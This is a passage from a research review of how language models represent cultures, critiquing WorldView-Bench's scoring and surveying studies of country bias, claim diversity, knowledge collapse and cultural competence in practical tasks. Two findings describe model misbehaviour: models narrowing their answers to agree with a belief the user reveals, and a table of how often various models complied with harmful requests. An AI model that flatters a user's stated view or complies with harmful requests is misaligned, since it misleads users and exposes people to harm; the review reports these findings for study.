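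The change is harder to interpret, because the agents represented the same cultures that the score counts. The paper defines its Islamic class by faith, morality and justice and by the Quran, the Hadith and al-Ghazali, and the Islamic agent's instructions were nearly identical. If seven agents each contribute a passage and the last agent merges them fairly, the cultures' shares will be nearly equal whatever the underlying model tends to do by itself. In the educational audit, the instructions even set the number of words each agent should write.

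The arithmetic supports this reading. Mushtaq and colleagues report that each of the eight perspectives received about 14% of the references, give or take 2 points, but eight shares of 14% add up to 112%. Eight shares between 12% and 16% also couldn't produce a score of 0.94, because the least even set that adds up to 100%, seven shares of 12% and one of 16%, scores above 0.99. The reported figures fit seven equal shares of about 14.3% with nothing under "Others", because ln 7 / ln 8 ≈ 0.94. The researchers suggest that the agents' instructions left few references for "Others". The system therefore seems to have scored about as high as seven equally prominent agents could.

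The experiment shows that GPT-4o can write from several perspectives on request and keep them all in a combined answer instead of letting one dominate. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding, mentioned earlier, that models can produce traditional or religious answers that they seldom give in ordinary sampling. But the experiment measures how well the system follows instructions, and a user who types a question into an ordinary chatbot gets the model's default answer.

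A harder test would score the system on perspectives that its designers had not assigned to any agent. For example, researchers could count references to Orthodox Christianity, Central Asian traditions or Yoruba religion and check whether the agents increase those too. If the effective number of perspectives rose only for the seven cultures with agents, the system would not have widened its range beyond those cultures.

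### Should every culture get an equal share?

A score of 1 requires each class to have exactly 12.5% of the references, a split that Mushtaq and colleagues call ideal. This target is defensible partly because, as Sorensen and colleagues point out, for many open-ended questions nobody knows how often people would give each answer, and it is hard to say which population a general chatbot should match. Equal shares at least avoid treating the best-documented culture as the normal one. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* also accepts that a tool for deliberation may give neglected views more prominence than their numbers would justify, provided that its developers say so and do not present the result as public opinion.

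However, the cultures on the list are not equally relevant to every question. An answer about returning colonial artefacts should probably give much more space to the countries that lost them and the museums that hold them than to the rest of the world. When Tolu asks about the conflict between individual choice and social expectations, she may want to hear how other Yoruba families have handled it. If a 400-word reply gave equal space to all eight classes, all of Africa would get 50 words, which is hardly enough for the thick description Geertz had in mind.

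Equal shares also depend on how the researchers define the classes. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* notes that splitting one perspective into two can increase its influence without anyone changing their mind. Suppose an answer draws half its references from the United States and half from France. All of them are Western, so the answer scores 0. If the researchers split the Western class into American and European classes, there would be nine classes and the same answer would score ln 2 / ln 9 = 0.32. An answer that drew equally on Yoruba, Amhara and Zulu traditions would still score 0, because all three belong to the African class.

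Besides overlapping, the classes leave out Christianity, which is central to the lives of many people in Africa and Latin America. These choices are reasonable for a first attempt. But Mushtaq and colleagues suggest using the score to guide further training, and a developer who trained a model to raise it would build the same choices into the product.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* observes that concentrated answers can also be right when people strongly agree, and that high entropy may reflect a model's uncertainty instead of real disagreement among people. On a medical question, such as what causes the boy's pain in the sickle-cell example, a high score could be a sign of false balance. Most questions in WorldView-Bench are more open than that, but some, like the one about putting work before personal life, mix evidence with values.

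### Mentions, accuracy and praise

Even with an ideal set of classes, the score would not measure the quality of an answer. It counts false references as much as true ones. A model could write that Confucius thought personal wishes never matter, that Africans always put the community first and that Indigenous people live in harmony with nature. GPT-4o could count these as three perspectives, though a reader from any of these places might consider them stereotypes. A short list of names can also score higher than a careful discussion of two traditions that disagree.

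The class definitions may encourage this. The paper associates the Western perspective with individualism, rationalism, democracy and human rights, and the Eastern one with collectivism, harmony and respect for tradition. If GPT-4o uses the same associations to sort implicit references, a defence of human rights will count as Western even when it comes from an Indian judge, and advice to consult one's parents may count as Eastern even in a story about Naples. The measured Western share would then partly reflect the classifier's associations. Mushtaq and colleagues describe human checks on the questions but none on how GPT-4o sorted the references. GPT-4o also wrote some of the answers it classified.

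The score also does not measure what kinds of reasons an answer gives, although these are central to multiplexity. Researchers could classify the reasons separately, for example as evidence, scripture, personal experience or moral argument.

The separate measure of sentiment does not solve these problems. With a plain prompt, responses were neutral towards cultures at least as often as positive, and a few were negative. With the multi-agent system, the paper reports that 67.7% were positive. Mushtaq and colleagues count this as progress because they think a model that is neutral about a culture is probably not treating it equally.

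That rule is doubtful. A neutral tone is normal in an encyclopedia, and a fair answer about colonial artefacts has to include criticism of the governments that took them. Praise can also oversimplify a culture. Each agent had instructions to represent a tradition's values, so positive language about them is unsurprising. It would be more useful to check whether a model judges similar conduct by the same standard in different cultures.

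### What free-form testing adds

Mushtaq and colleagues give several reasons for using open questions. Preset options restrict a model to the researcher's categories and hide its reasoning. Reference answers introduce the biases of the people who write them, and they take time and money to produce. A set of questions without answers is also less likely to end up in training data.

The first reason is only partly convincing, because GPT-4o sorts every reference into eight classes, which brings back the researcher's categories. The model under test can write anything about Georgia or the Pacific islands, but GPT-4o has to put those references into classes that were not designed for them. Open questions are useful mainly because they show what a model mentions unprompted, and the ranking of the models suggests that this differs from what it knows. With a plain prompt, Llama 3.1 8B scored highest,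 ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, although it is one of the smallest models and few people would expect it to know more about the world's cultures than those two.

The paper's second research question is how far models' inclusivity varies between free-form and closed-form tests, but the paper reports only free-form results for the eight models. It cites BLEnD and NormAd as closed-form tests, but those measure knowledge of daily life and etiquette, so their scores would not answer the question either. The claim that free-form testing uncovers biases that closed tests miss is therefore plausible but untested here. To test it, researchers could turn the 175 questions into multiple-choice items, with options that defend different positions from different traditions, and give both versions to the same models. If both versions ranked the models alike, the cheaper one might be enough for comparing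 models.

The researchers acknowledge other limits. GPT-4o may miss subtle references or misclassify them, and because OpenAI controls the model, others may not be able to repeat the measurements later. The human reviewers also had cultural assumptions, and the team plans to recruit people from more places. All the questions are in English, which may hide common sense that people express only in their own languages. The multi-agent system costs more to run than a single model, although its agents write short contributions instead of full answers. The researchers do not list the overlap between the agents and the scoring classes among these limits, though it is the main reason to doubt the 0.94.

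### Asking people whether an answer includes them

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage of human views instead of the balance of cultural references. The study used 60 questions and eight models, and its 1,208 participants, who were representative of the United States, rated how well a response represented their own view. The researchers grouped the ratings into clusters of opinion and counted a cluster as covered if its rating passed a threshold. A model's score is the share of clusters that its responses cover, so here 0.40 means 40% of the clusters. The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41, and DeepSeek V3 scored highest.

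In this test, a passing mention of a view counts only if the people who hold that view recognise it. The score does not require a model to give every view the same space. But the participants were all in the United States, so the results provide little evidence about whether a model includes Yoruba or Korean views. The score is also a single number, so two models could both cover 40% of the clusters while leaving out different people.

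*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) splits real written discussions into separate claims and checks how many a model's answer covers. Coverage fell when the user revealed a belief, because models tended to go along with it. WorldView-Bench would miss this effect because its questions include no information about the person asking. If Tolu said she thought her parents were being unreasonable, she might hear fewer of the views she would need to understand them. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) compares models' texts with individual people's responses without choosing categories in advance, which avoids disputes about where one culture ends and another begins.

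None of these methods yet gives a score for inclusivity across countries. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, which covers work up to mid-October 2026, found no study that measured coverage of reasonable views separately for different countries or social groups. It proposes asking several well-sampled groups the same contested question and recording which views each group considers relevant or defensible. A model would then get no credit for a stereotype just because it named the right culture. With this data, developers could report coverage for each group alongside the average, which can be high even if a model serves seven groups well and ignores the eighth.

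## Which countries and whose knowledge appear in answers to open questions?

*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o answered "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but "green" when asked what colour a pumpkin is in Japan. The model had the local fact but left it out by default. WorldView-Bench's eight broad classes are too coarse to register this kind of omission, so other researchers count the countries models mention or the separate claims models make.

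### Letting the model choose the place

*Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tests eight models with 1,320 questions in 24 languages. The questions cover 66 subjects, from etiquette to labour markets, and leave the location open. One question is what values shape family life "in region/place", with instructions to answer briefly and choose the place. The models included GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3.2. A language model then listed the countries in each answer. The researchers checked its lists by hand for 264 answers in English, Spanish, Catalan and Basque, and 98% were correct.

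Models mostly chose a country where the language of the question is official. The share of these answers ranged from 43% for Command-R to 78% for GPT-4o mini. Among other countries, Japan was the most common choice for five models and the United States for two, and the two countries tied for Gemini.

The averages hide large differences between languages. The table shows the results for all eight models together.

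| Language of the question | Countries where it is official (%) | Japan (%) | United States (%) | No usable answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 31 | 27 | 19 | 2 |
| Chinese | 48 | 20 | 14 | 2 |
| Russian | 36 | 13 | 6 | 2 |
| Korean | 59 | 10 | 12 | 15 |
| Spanish | 66 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Hausa | 51 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 31 |
| Assamese | 83 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 |

In English, models chose Japan more often than the United States, although Japan has only about 1.5% of the world's people. But more than half of all the references to Japan in languages other than Japanese came from answers in English, Chinese, Russian and Korean. Japan was ahead of the United States in half of the 22 languages other than English and Japanese, and behind it in the rest. It is therefore fair to call the models "obsessed" based on their English answers, but an exaggeration based on their Hausa ones.

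The countries' ranking also varied by subject. The United States led on geography and the economy, and Japan fell to third or fourth on politics and history.

Models named more countries in languages with more text online. The rank correlation between a language's share of Common Crawl and the number of countries in the answers was 0.84. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues treat the narrow range of countries in languages with less online text as a weakness, but someone who asks in Assamese about family life probably wants to read about Assam. Focusing on places where the language is spoken is harder to defend when the answers favour only some of them. France received 78% of the references to French-speaking countries, though most French speakers live elsewhere. In English, nearly all references to English-speaking countries went to the United States, India and Britain, although English is also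 an official language of Nigeria.

Telling a model to choose a place makes it easy to count which countries it picks by default, but few users write such prompts. If Tolu asked what values shape family life, a chatbot might answer in general terms or ask where she lives. The study also doesn't compare models with people. People told to pick any country as an example might often choose Japan too, because it is famous and, to many of them, distinctive.

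### Before and after instruction tuning

To find out when in training the preference for Japan appears, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared eight pretrained models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families with the finished assistants that developers had made from them. All the questions were in English. On average, the assistants named more countries than the pretrained models (149 against 116) but spread their answers less evenly. Evenness, which the study measures with the same kind of entropy score as WorldView-Bench, fell from 0.73 to 0.65. Both changes can occur together because a model can mention 30 new countries once each while naming Japan in a quarter of its answers.

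The researchers conclude that this later training pulls models towards both Japan and the United States. Their counts support the conclusion much better for Japan than for the United States. Mentions of Japan rose in all eight pairs, from an average of 148 to 341, while mentions of the United States rose in four pairs and fell in four.

Most of the change in the OLMo models had already happened by the end of instruction tuning, before any further training. This is visible because their developers also release the version from that stage. Olmo-3-7B mentioned Japan 35 times as a pretrained model, 395 times after instruction tuning and 478 times in its final version. In OLMo-2-7B, mentions of the United States rose from 97 to 520.

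Part of the difference could come from the test. The researchers had to give the pretrained models sample questions and answers to imitate, and two of the sample answers named a country. They discarded any answer that only repeated one of those countries. Before tuning, Olmo-3-7B had no usable answer to 608 of the 1,320 questions, but this cannot explain the rise in Japan's share, which went from about 5% to 32% of the usable answers. Japan and the United States also remained prominent when the researchers gave three finished OLMo models the pretrained models' prompt.

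Nobody has yet explained why the country is Japan. People who write example answers for tuning may often use Japan to illustrate cultural difference, but the study did not examine the tuning data. Sahu and colleagues, who did examine such data, found that India was the most common location in their main sample, so the number of mentions alone may not explain the result. *LLMs and Cultural Values*, which gave ten models questions from two values surveys, also found a persistent lean towards the values of Japan, along with those of the Netherlands, Germany and the United States.

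### The United States as an extra answer

A second study, *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026), asked 32 models 44 factual questions in 12 languages without telling them to choose a country. The correct answer to a question such as "What is the emergency phone number?" depends on the country, and the language is the only clue to which one the user means. The models were newer than those in most of this research and included GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

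The researchers measured how far models favour American answers when the question is not in English:

B = P_observed − P_expected

B is the share of responses that include the American answer minus the share of correct local answers that happen to match it. In the dataset, for example, Indonesia and the United States both have a drinking age of 21. On average, the American answer appeared in 50% of responses, against an expected 26%, so B was 0.24. It ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4.

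In most of these cases, the user still got the right information. In 17.5% of responses, the model gave a correct local answer and added the American one. For example, it answered a Korean question about dialling codes with the codes for Korea, the United States and Japan. In 6.5%, the American answer replaced the local one. Asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, the model gave the date of the American constitution. These replacements matter much more to a user than an unnecessary extra line, though both raise B equally.

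Instruction tuning increased the American bias in every model family that Mor-Lan and colleagues compared, but it also tended to make models treat countries that share a language more evenly. Before tuning, a model was more likely to give only one country's answer. Afterwards it listed several, which gave smaller countries a better chance of appearing but usually added the United States as well. The increase in the number of answers had a correlation of 0.95 with the increase in American bias. Some of that correlation comes from the measure itself, since a longer list is more likely to include an American answer.

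This also helps reconcile the two studies. Models often picked Japan when Fernandez de Landa and colleagues made them choose an example, and often mentioned the United States when Mor-Lan and colleagues let them hedge. The studies also asked different questions. The American bias was between 0.23 and 0.30 for questions about language and the state, but only 0.07 for questions about leisure and culture, which are closer to the subjects on which Japan did well.

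Naming the country in the prompt removed the ambiguity but only some of the bias. American answers made up a larger share of the mistakes in more accurate models.

### Places that never come up

Counting countries can also reveal omission, which Qadri and colleagues treat as one of two forms of cultural erasure. They tested four kinds of chatbot built on PaLM 2, Google's 2023 model, with requests such as "I like art. Which city should I visit?" The seven requests each named a different interest, such as history, museums or spiritual journeys. The researchers sent each request to each chatbot ten times, which produced 280 responses.

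| Region | Responses that mention it (%) | Most common city, with its share of the region's mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Southern Europe | 48.9 | Rome (39%) |
| Western Europe | 41.1 | Paris (94%) |
| Eastern Asia | 40.7 | Tokyo (49%) |
| Northern Europe | 27.9 | London (100%) |
| Southern Asia | 8.9 | Varanasi (68%) |
| Southern Africa | 4.3 | Cape Town (100%) |
| Northern Africa | 2.9 | Marrakech (60%) |
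| Western, Central and Eastern Africa | 0 | none |

No response recommended a city in Nigeria or anywhere else in West Africa. Even in Northern Europe, a favoured region, the model suggested only London. South Asian cities came up mainly for spiritual journeys, and African cities came up either not at all or only for a few requests, such as the one for "authentic places".

The harm arises if millions of people receive the same few names, even though recommending Paris to a single art lover is good advice. The study did not compare the model with a guidebook or a travel agent, so it does not show whether either would have done better.

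Simplification, the other form of erasure, affects places that do appear. Qadri and colleagues collected 2,500 descriptions of 50 cities from an earlier model, PaLM, and three raters marked the themes in each one. Eight of the ten cities whose descriptions mentioned culture most often were in the West, while nine of the ten whose descriptions mentioned it least often were in Africa or Asia. Seven of the ten cities whose descriptions mentioned economic conditions most often were African or Asian. The researchers compare this with Western media's long tradition of presenting Europe as a place of art and Africa as a place of development problems.

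The contrast is real, but less stark than "one-dimensional" suggests. Raters found culture in 21.4% of the descriptions of African cities and economic conditions in 20.0%, so the descriptions did not focus on the economy at the expense of culture. However, one of the five prompts asked specifically about a city's culture. A model that mentioned the culture of African cities only in reply to that prompt would score 20%, close to the 21.4% observed. The study does not separate the results by prompt, which would show whether models also mentioned culture when the prompt didn't ask about it.

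The 11 raters were all from India and may not have recognised every reference to culture in Lagos or Lima. They did the rating in December 2022, so the percentages describe a model that is now several generations old. The method remains more useful than the percentages, because it detects differences in how a model portrays two cities that it mentions equally often.

### How to count what a model claims

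Two descriptions of Lagos could both be about culture but make different claims, so *What and Whose Knowledge?* counts claims. It defines epistemic diversity as the variety of claims about the world in a set of texts, and measures it for 27 models on 155 topics. Some topics are general, such as marriage and democracy, but most are people or events associated with one of 12 countries, such as the Tigray War in Ethiopia or Seollal, the Korean new year.

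The researchers put each topic into 200 templates based on real requests, such as "write me an essay about [topic]." Another model, Llama 3.1 70B, then broke the 1.7 million responses into about 70 million short, self-contained claims.

Next, software grouped claims that mean the same thing, so that each implies the other. For example, it would group "Guests at Yoruba weddings wear matching cloth" with "At Yoruba weddings, the guests dress in the same fabric." It would not add "Guests at Yoruba weddings wear matching blue cloth," because neither of the other claims implies that the cloth is blue. The researchers preferred this rule to a measure of similarity because similar sentences can contradict each other. On one common measure, the statements that Claude Shannon is and is not the father of information theory have a similarity of 0.94 out of 1.

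The last step is to calculate Hill–Shannon diversity, the effective number e^H introduced earlier, from the share of claims in each group. Suppose a model makes ten claims about weddings. Seven say that the bride wears white, and three other claims appear once each. The shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the effective number is 2.6. This is lower than the number of distinct claims, four, because one claim dominates. A second model that makes five different claims twice each has an effective number of 5, so it is about twice as diverse.

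Rare claims turn up only in large samples, so a varied model could look less varied than it is if its sample is too small. The researchers used a method from ecologists, who face the same problem when they count species. They estimated how much of each model's full range its sample covered, then reduced the samples so that all covered the same share.

### More variety than before, less than a web search

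Among models dating from late 2022 to August 2025, epistemic diversity rose from one generation to the next in the Llama, Gemma and OpenAI families, but not in Qwen. GPT-5 scored highest, averaging 2,621 effective claims per topic, more than five times as many as GPT-4o.

Every model scored below an ordinary web search. The researchers collected up to 40 pages from Google for each topic, and these scored an average of 3,110, or 18.7% more than GPT-5. They consider this a low estimate because the pages had captured less of their full range than the models' answers had. The models averaged about 940 when answering from memory. Retrieval, which here meant adding passages from the search results to the prompt, raised that average by about 657.

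Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones. The researchers suspect that large models memorise more and so repeat the same well-known facts. Small models may also score higher because they make more mistakes. The measure does not check whether a claim is true, so ten different wrong dates for a battle would count as ten claims. More detailed writing also scores higher, since "matching blue cloth" counts separately from "matching cloth". Some of GPT-5's lead may therefore come from more specific writing, which is useful to readers, rather than from a wider range of views.

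The same doubt affects the comparison between countries. Without retrieval, most countries had similar scores, but Ethiopia and a few others scored higher. Models may know an unusual variety of things about Ethiopia, or they may be inventing more. Ethiopia's very low scores in BLEnD make the second explanation worth checking, although BLEnD asked about daily life rather than famous people and events.

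The gains from retrieval were largest for general topics and for the United States, India, Russia, France and China. They depended strongly on how varied the search results were, and the researchers searched from the United States. A search from Addis Ababa or in Amharic might have found different pages.

### English accounts of other countries

To see whose knowledge the models were repeating, *What and Whose Knowledge?* compared their claims for eight of the countries with Wikipedia articles on the same topics, in English and in the main local language. For five countries, the answers reflected significantly more of the English article than of the local one. The other three showed no significant difference. A user who asks in English about a Brazilian politician is thus more likely to read what English speakers have written about her.

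All the prompts were in English, which probably favours English sources, so the result may not hold for a Brazilian asking in Portuguese. However, other evidence also suggests a bias towards English. *WikiOriginQA* (2026) traced facts to the language edition of Wikipedia they came from, and found that models answered more accurately when a fact came from an English article or had spread into English. Facts that never reach English may also be more obscure, so those questions may have been harder for that reason.

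Kay and colleagues call one form of this bias hermeneutical ignorance. For example, a model might accurately describe a Yoruba naming ceremony in the terms of an English-language encyclopedia but leave out the terms that would explain what it means to the family.

### Are answers becoming narrower?

The findings seem to conflict, but they come from counts of different things.

| Study | What it counts | What changed |
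|---|---|---|
| Fernandez de Landa and colleagues | Countries that a model picks as examples | Finished assistants named more countries but concentrated on fewer |
| Mor-Lan and colleagues | Local and American facts in an answer | Instruction tuning added American answers and evened out countries that share a language |
| *What and Whose Knowledge?*, main measure | Distinct claims about a given topic | Newer models made more of them in three of four families |
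| *What and Whose Knowledge?*, second measure | Overall similarity between responses | Little changed over time, except in the first Gemma model and GPT-5 |

The first two studies compare a model before and after tuning, while the third compares finished models from different years. A new assistant can therefore be more varied than last year's and still choose countries less evenly than the pretrained model it came from. The third study also fixed the topics, so a model asked about marriage could score well by making a thousand distinct claims, all about Japan and the United States. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a paper on when varied outputs are desirable, sets representation of diverse regions, languages and identities as the goal for cultural knowledge, which an increase in claims alone would not meet.

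The last row of the table shows the researchers' check on their own result. They applied a method from an earlier paper, *Artificial Hivemind* by Jiang and colleagues, which converts each response into a list of numbers and averages the similarity of every pair. Most of the upward trend disappeared, along with the effects of retrieval and model size. The researchers argue that this method is too crude, since two essays on the Berlin Wall will resemble each other whatever facts they contain. That is a good reason to count claims instead when the question is about information. But essays can also be alike in structure and emphasis, and a count of claims would miss that similarity. The evidence for growing variety is therefore strong for the facts models supply, but much weaker for how they present a subject.

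Web search scored higher than the models on both measures, so the University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) presents the study as a warning, although the paper itself emphasises progress. Both are fair readings of the data. If people who used to search the web now ask a chatbot that answers from memory, the range of claims available to them shrinks, even while chatbots improve. However, the comparison applies to people as a group, because one person seldom reads 40 pages on a topic or sends a chatbot 200 requests about it.

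### Knowledge collapse

The long-term fear is knowledge collapse, in which people come to rely on AI systems that pass on a shrinking share of human knowledge. Researchers distinguish this from model collapse, a technical fault that develops when models train on model-generated text. Model collapse could contribute to knowledge collapse, since chatbots now write some of the web pages that future chatbots will train on.

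Damian Hodel and Jevin West simulated that loop in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*. They divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among one, two, four or sixteen copies of a small model. Each copy trained on its share and generated new text. They then pooled and shuffled the output, divided it again, and repeated the process for ten rounds. After each round, they tested how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text.

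A single model trained on all the data did best at first but deteriorated quickly. Over ten rounds, four models did best on average, and the ideal number of models grew with the number of rounds. Hodel and West suggest that models with different training can correct each other's errors. Using a larger model worsened a single model's decline, while replacing 10% of the generated text with original text in each round reduced it.

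These models had at most about 350 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than leading models have. The experiment also measured how well they predicted English Wikipedia, so it cannot show which cultures would disappear first. It does indicate that variety would fall if models learned mainly from text like their own. The number of claims rose up to 2025, which suggests that this had not yet narrowed the output of the major model families. Retrieval is also at risk, because it adds variety only if the pages it finds contain something the model would not have written.

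## How does a person's culture change the way a model behaves in practical tasks?

Tolu cares whether a chatbot gives her a wedding budget she can use, not how many countries or distinct claims its answers contain. Testing what a model knows or values is called intrinsic evaluation, and testing how it performs in a task like hers is called extrinsic evaluation. Bhatt and Diaz (2024), in *Extrinsic Evaluation of Cultural Competence in Large Language Models*, took these terms from older work on language software. They compare the first to a person's knowledge of a culture and the second to the skill of using that knowledge when talking to someone from that culture.

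A model with a good intrinsic score may not do as well on practical tasks, because a quiz question gives it information it would otherwise have to infer. A question about *aso ebi* names the culture and makes clear that the custom matters. To write Tolu's budget, a model has to work out where she lives, recall the custom and realise that it costs money.

### What changes when a prompt names a nationality

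Bhatt and Diaz asked GPT-3.5 and five small open models to write children's stories on 35 topics and explain 345 other topics, each for readers of 193 nationalities. The texts differed more between nationalities than between repeated answers for the same nationality. In one pair of stories, Tommy finds a red apple in a small American town and Raj plays near a mango tree in an Indian village. The most distinctive words in GPT-3.5's stories for Nigerian children were mostly Yoruba names such as Tunde and Kemi, but they also included Simba and Zuri, which come from Swahili, an East African language.

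The researchers then checked whether countries with similar survey values received similar texts. The correlation was very weak, slightly positive for Hofstede's dimensions and slightly negative for the World Values Survey. They conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic measures do not correlate, but this goes further than their data. They never gave the six models a survey, so they cannot say whether a model with better survey scores writes better stories. Their similarity measure also counts shared words, so texts for two countries with the same values can score as different because they mention different names, foods and parliaments.

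*Beyond Surface Cues* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence because it tested the same models on both kinds of task. It measured gender stereotypes about 18 occupations in 12 models, in English, French and Chinese (nine of the models in French). The models either chose a gendered word to complete a sentence about an occupation or wrote a story or news article about someone in it. The stereotype score is the share of stereotypical choices minus the share of opposite ones. In English it was 0.5 to 0.8 for sentences, 0.1 to 0.4 for stories and about 0 for news. In Chinese the scores for the three tasks overlapped, so the difference between tasks depended on the language.

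In the English news articles, the models made most of the people women, whatever the job. The stereotypical and opposite cases therefore roughly cancelled out, giving a score of 0 even though the models were not even-handed.

### When names pass for cultural understanding

The example of Raj and the mango tree is also hard to interpret, because a model could produce both stories from one plot by swapping the names and the fruit. A researcher who counted Indian words would still record a cultural adaptation.

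Feng and colleagues tried to measure how much such cues contribute. They extracted 4,562 "cultural markers" (such as foods, festivals, institutions and personal names) from the stories and articles. A model judge rated each marker's relevance to the English-, French- and Chinese-speaking contexts from 1 to 7. On average, markers scored 2.4 to 4.8 points higher for the context that matched the text's language, which looks like good evidence of cultural grounding.

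The researchers then trained a simple classifier to predict which language a marker came from, and removed the obvious clues in two steps. The example shows what would happen to one marker from a Chinese text.

| What the classifier sees | Example | Correct guesses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The original marker | 川菜 | 99.1 |
| Its English translation | Sichuan cuisine | 72.1 |
| The translation with names masked | [name] cuisine | 55.8 |
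| Nothing useful (chance) | | 33.3 |

Most of the classifier's success therefore came from wording and names. But names are also part of a culture, and masking "Sichuan" removes information about the food as well as a clue to the text's origin. The final 55.8% does not measure understanding, because a stereotype can reveal a text's origin as well as an insight can. The experiment shows that a text can be easy to identify as Chinese without containing much about Chinese life. It covers only the 6.6% of stories and articles in which the software found any markers.

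A control that works in one language may fail in another. Feng and colleagues also deleted characters' names and words such as "she", then used a classifier to predict the main character's gender. The classifier's score, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from almost 1 to between 0.63 and 0.77 in English and Chinese. In French it stayed above 0.95 because adjectives and participles still showed the gender.

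### Writing with a model's suggestions

Cultural detail can also disappear from a person's own writing when a model suggests text. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment with 60 Indians and 58 Americans. Each person wrote in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and drafted an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, 65 of them, chosen at random, saw short suggestions from GPT-4o. The first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

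With GPT-4o's suggestions, the average similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic rose from 0.48 to 0.54, where 1 is the maximum. Texts within each group also became more alike, so part of the increase reflects a general loss of variety. But the suggestions moved Indians towards Americans' unaided style more than they moved Americans towards Indians'. That may be partly because Indians used the suggestions more, taking about 53% of their text from them, compared with 42% for Americans.

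The suggestions changed more than the choice of foods and festivals. A classifier that guessed whether an Indian or an American had written the leave request was right 83% of the time without suggestions and 60% with them. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55% of the time for the requests written with suggestions. Requests for leave are formulaic, though, and there were only 65 of them, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

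The texts about Diwali and biryani show the cultural detail that was lost when people wrote with suggestions. One unaided writer described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family, while one who used suggestions ended on "happiness and warmth". Another unaided writer explained how to make biryani in the Malabar style and what to serve with it, while one with suggestions praised the dish's "rich flavors and spices". The evidence that suggestions changed people's preferences is much weaker. Sushi was a favourite food in three Indian essays written with suggestions and in none written without them, but Christmas was about equally popular in both groups.

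Suggestions cut the average writing time by 35% for Indians and 30% for Americans, and the time saved did not differ significantly between the two groups. Agarwal and colleagues also conclude that Americans benefited more, but this depends on dividing each person's writing speed by the number of suggestions they accepted, which automatically gives a lower figure to people who accept more.

### Working out where the user lives

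GPT-4o did switch to Indian suggestions once a writer had typed something Indian. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) found in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* that other models often fail to act on such clues. They tested whether models use local units and currencies, where there is a clear right answer. In one conversation, the user mentions buying a thermometer from the French retailer Fnac and then asks about the temperature in a picture, so the model should answer in Celsius.

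With one clue, the best model in each of four families could name the user's country about 80% of the time when asked, and with two clues it was almost always right. The same models used the right units much less often. In the larger models, the gap mostly closed when the prompt told them to infer the user's background before answering, so they could work out the country and knew its units but did not combine the two without help. When a conversation gave no clues, several models guessed that the user was American, but models mostly answered in metric units. The models tested were small or inexpensive, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so the strongest models may do better.

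Users can convert a temperature given in an unfamiliar unit, but they may not notice when an answer about pensions describes another country's law. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) asked seven American and Chinese models about 60 topics, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", in English and Chinese without naming a country. A bilingual annotator labelled the country that each of the 2,520 answers assumed. The table combines the seven models' results under two of the three instructions tested.

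| Language and instruction | United States (%) | China (%) | Another country (%) | Several countries or none (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, no instruction | 24 | 4 | 1 | 72 |
| English, "give only one answer" | 75 | 1 | 16 | 9 |
| Chinese, no instruction | 1 | 51 | 0 | 48 |
| Chinese, "give only one answer" | 2 | 53 | 1 | 43 |

All seven models leaned towards the United States in English and towards China in Chinese, wherever their developers were based. Guessing China from Chinese is often reasonable, but it is wrong for a Chinese speaker who has moved to Canada. English is a much weaker clue to where a user lives, and most English answers sensibly avoided choosing one country unless told to. The 75% figure shows which country models default to when they have to choose, not the share of ordinary users who get American rules. Real users also tend to give more context than a short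 phrase.

Wang and Suresh recommend that a chatbot ask where the user lives, or state at the start which country's rules it is describing. Otherwise, someone who asks in English how to register a marriage could prepare the wrong documents.

### Noticing a problem that nobody mentions

Users sometimes don't realise that a request involves a cultural mistake, so they don't ask about it. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes requests in which such a mistake is a minor detail of a larger task, with 100 requests for each of ten countries, in one language per country. For example, a user in Türkiye might want help with a plan that includes throwing away bread, which many people there consider disrespectful. In NormAd, models were asked to judge whether behaviour was acceptable, but in these requests the model has to point out the problem without being asked.

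Ten leading models pointed out the problem in 83.2% of short requests where it was the main subject, but in only 49.9% of the longer ones. All ten did worse on the longer requests. The researchers chose these requests to be tricky, so the drop may be smaller in everyday use. A model also had to mention the problem to get credit, so one that suggested something better without mentioning it was penalised. Even so, a 33-point drop is strong evidence that models often fail to apply knowledge they have.

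Average scores ranged from 69.5% for the United States to 37.7% for India. Because the test used only one language per country, it cannot separate a model's knowledge of India from its ability in Hindi. Most of the 27 models built for particular countries, including several large models, scored below 15% on their own country.

The benchmark also measures safety in the ordinary sense, by checking how often models give in to harmful requests set in the same countries.

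| Model | Gave in to harmful requests (%) | Noticed cultural problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.8 | 68.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.4 | 76.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.1 | 64.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92.0 | 11.5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 98.8 | 13.8 |

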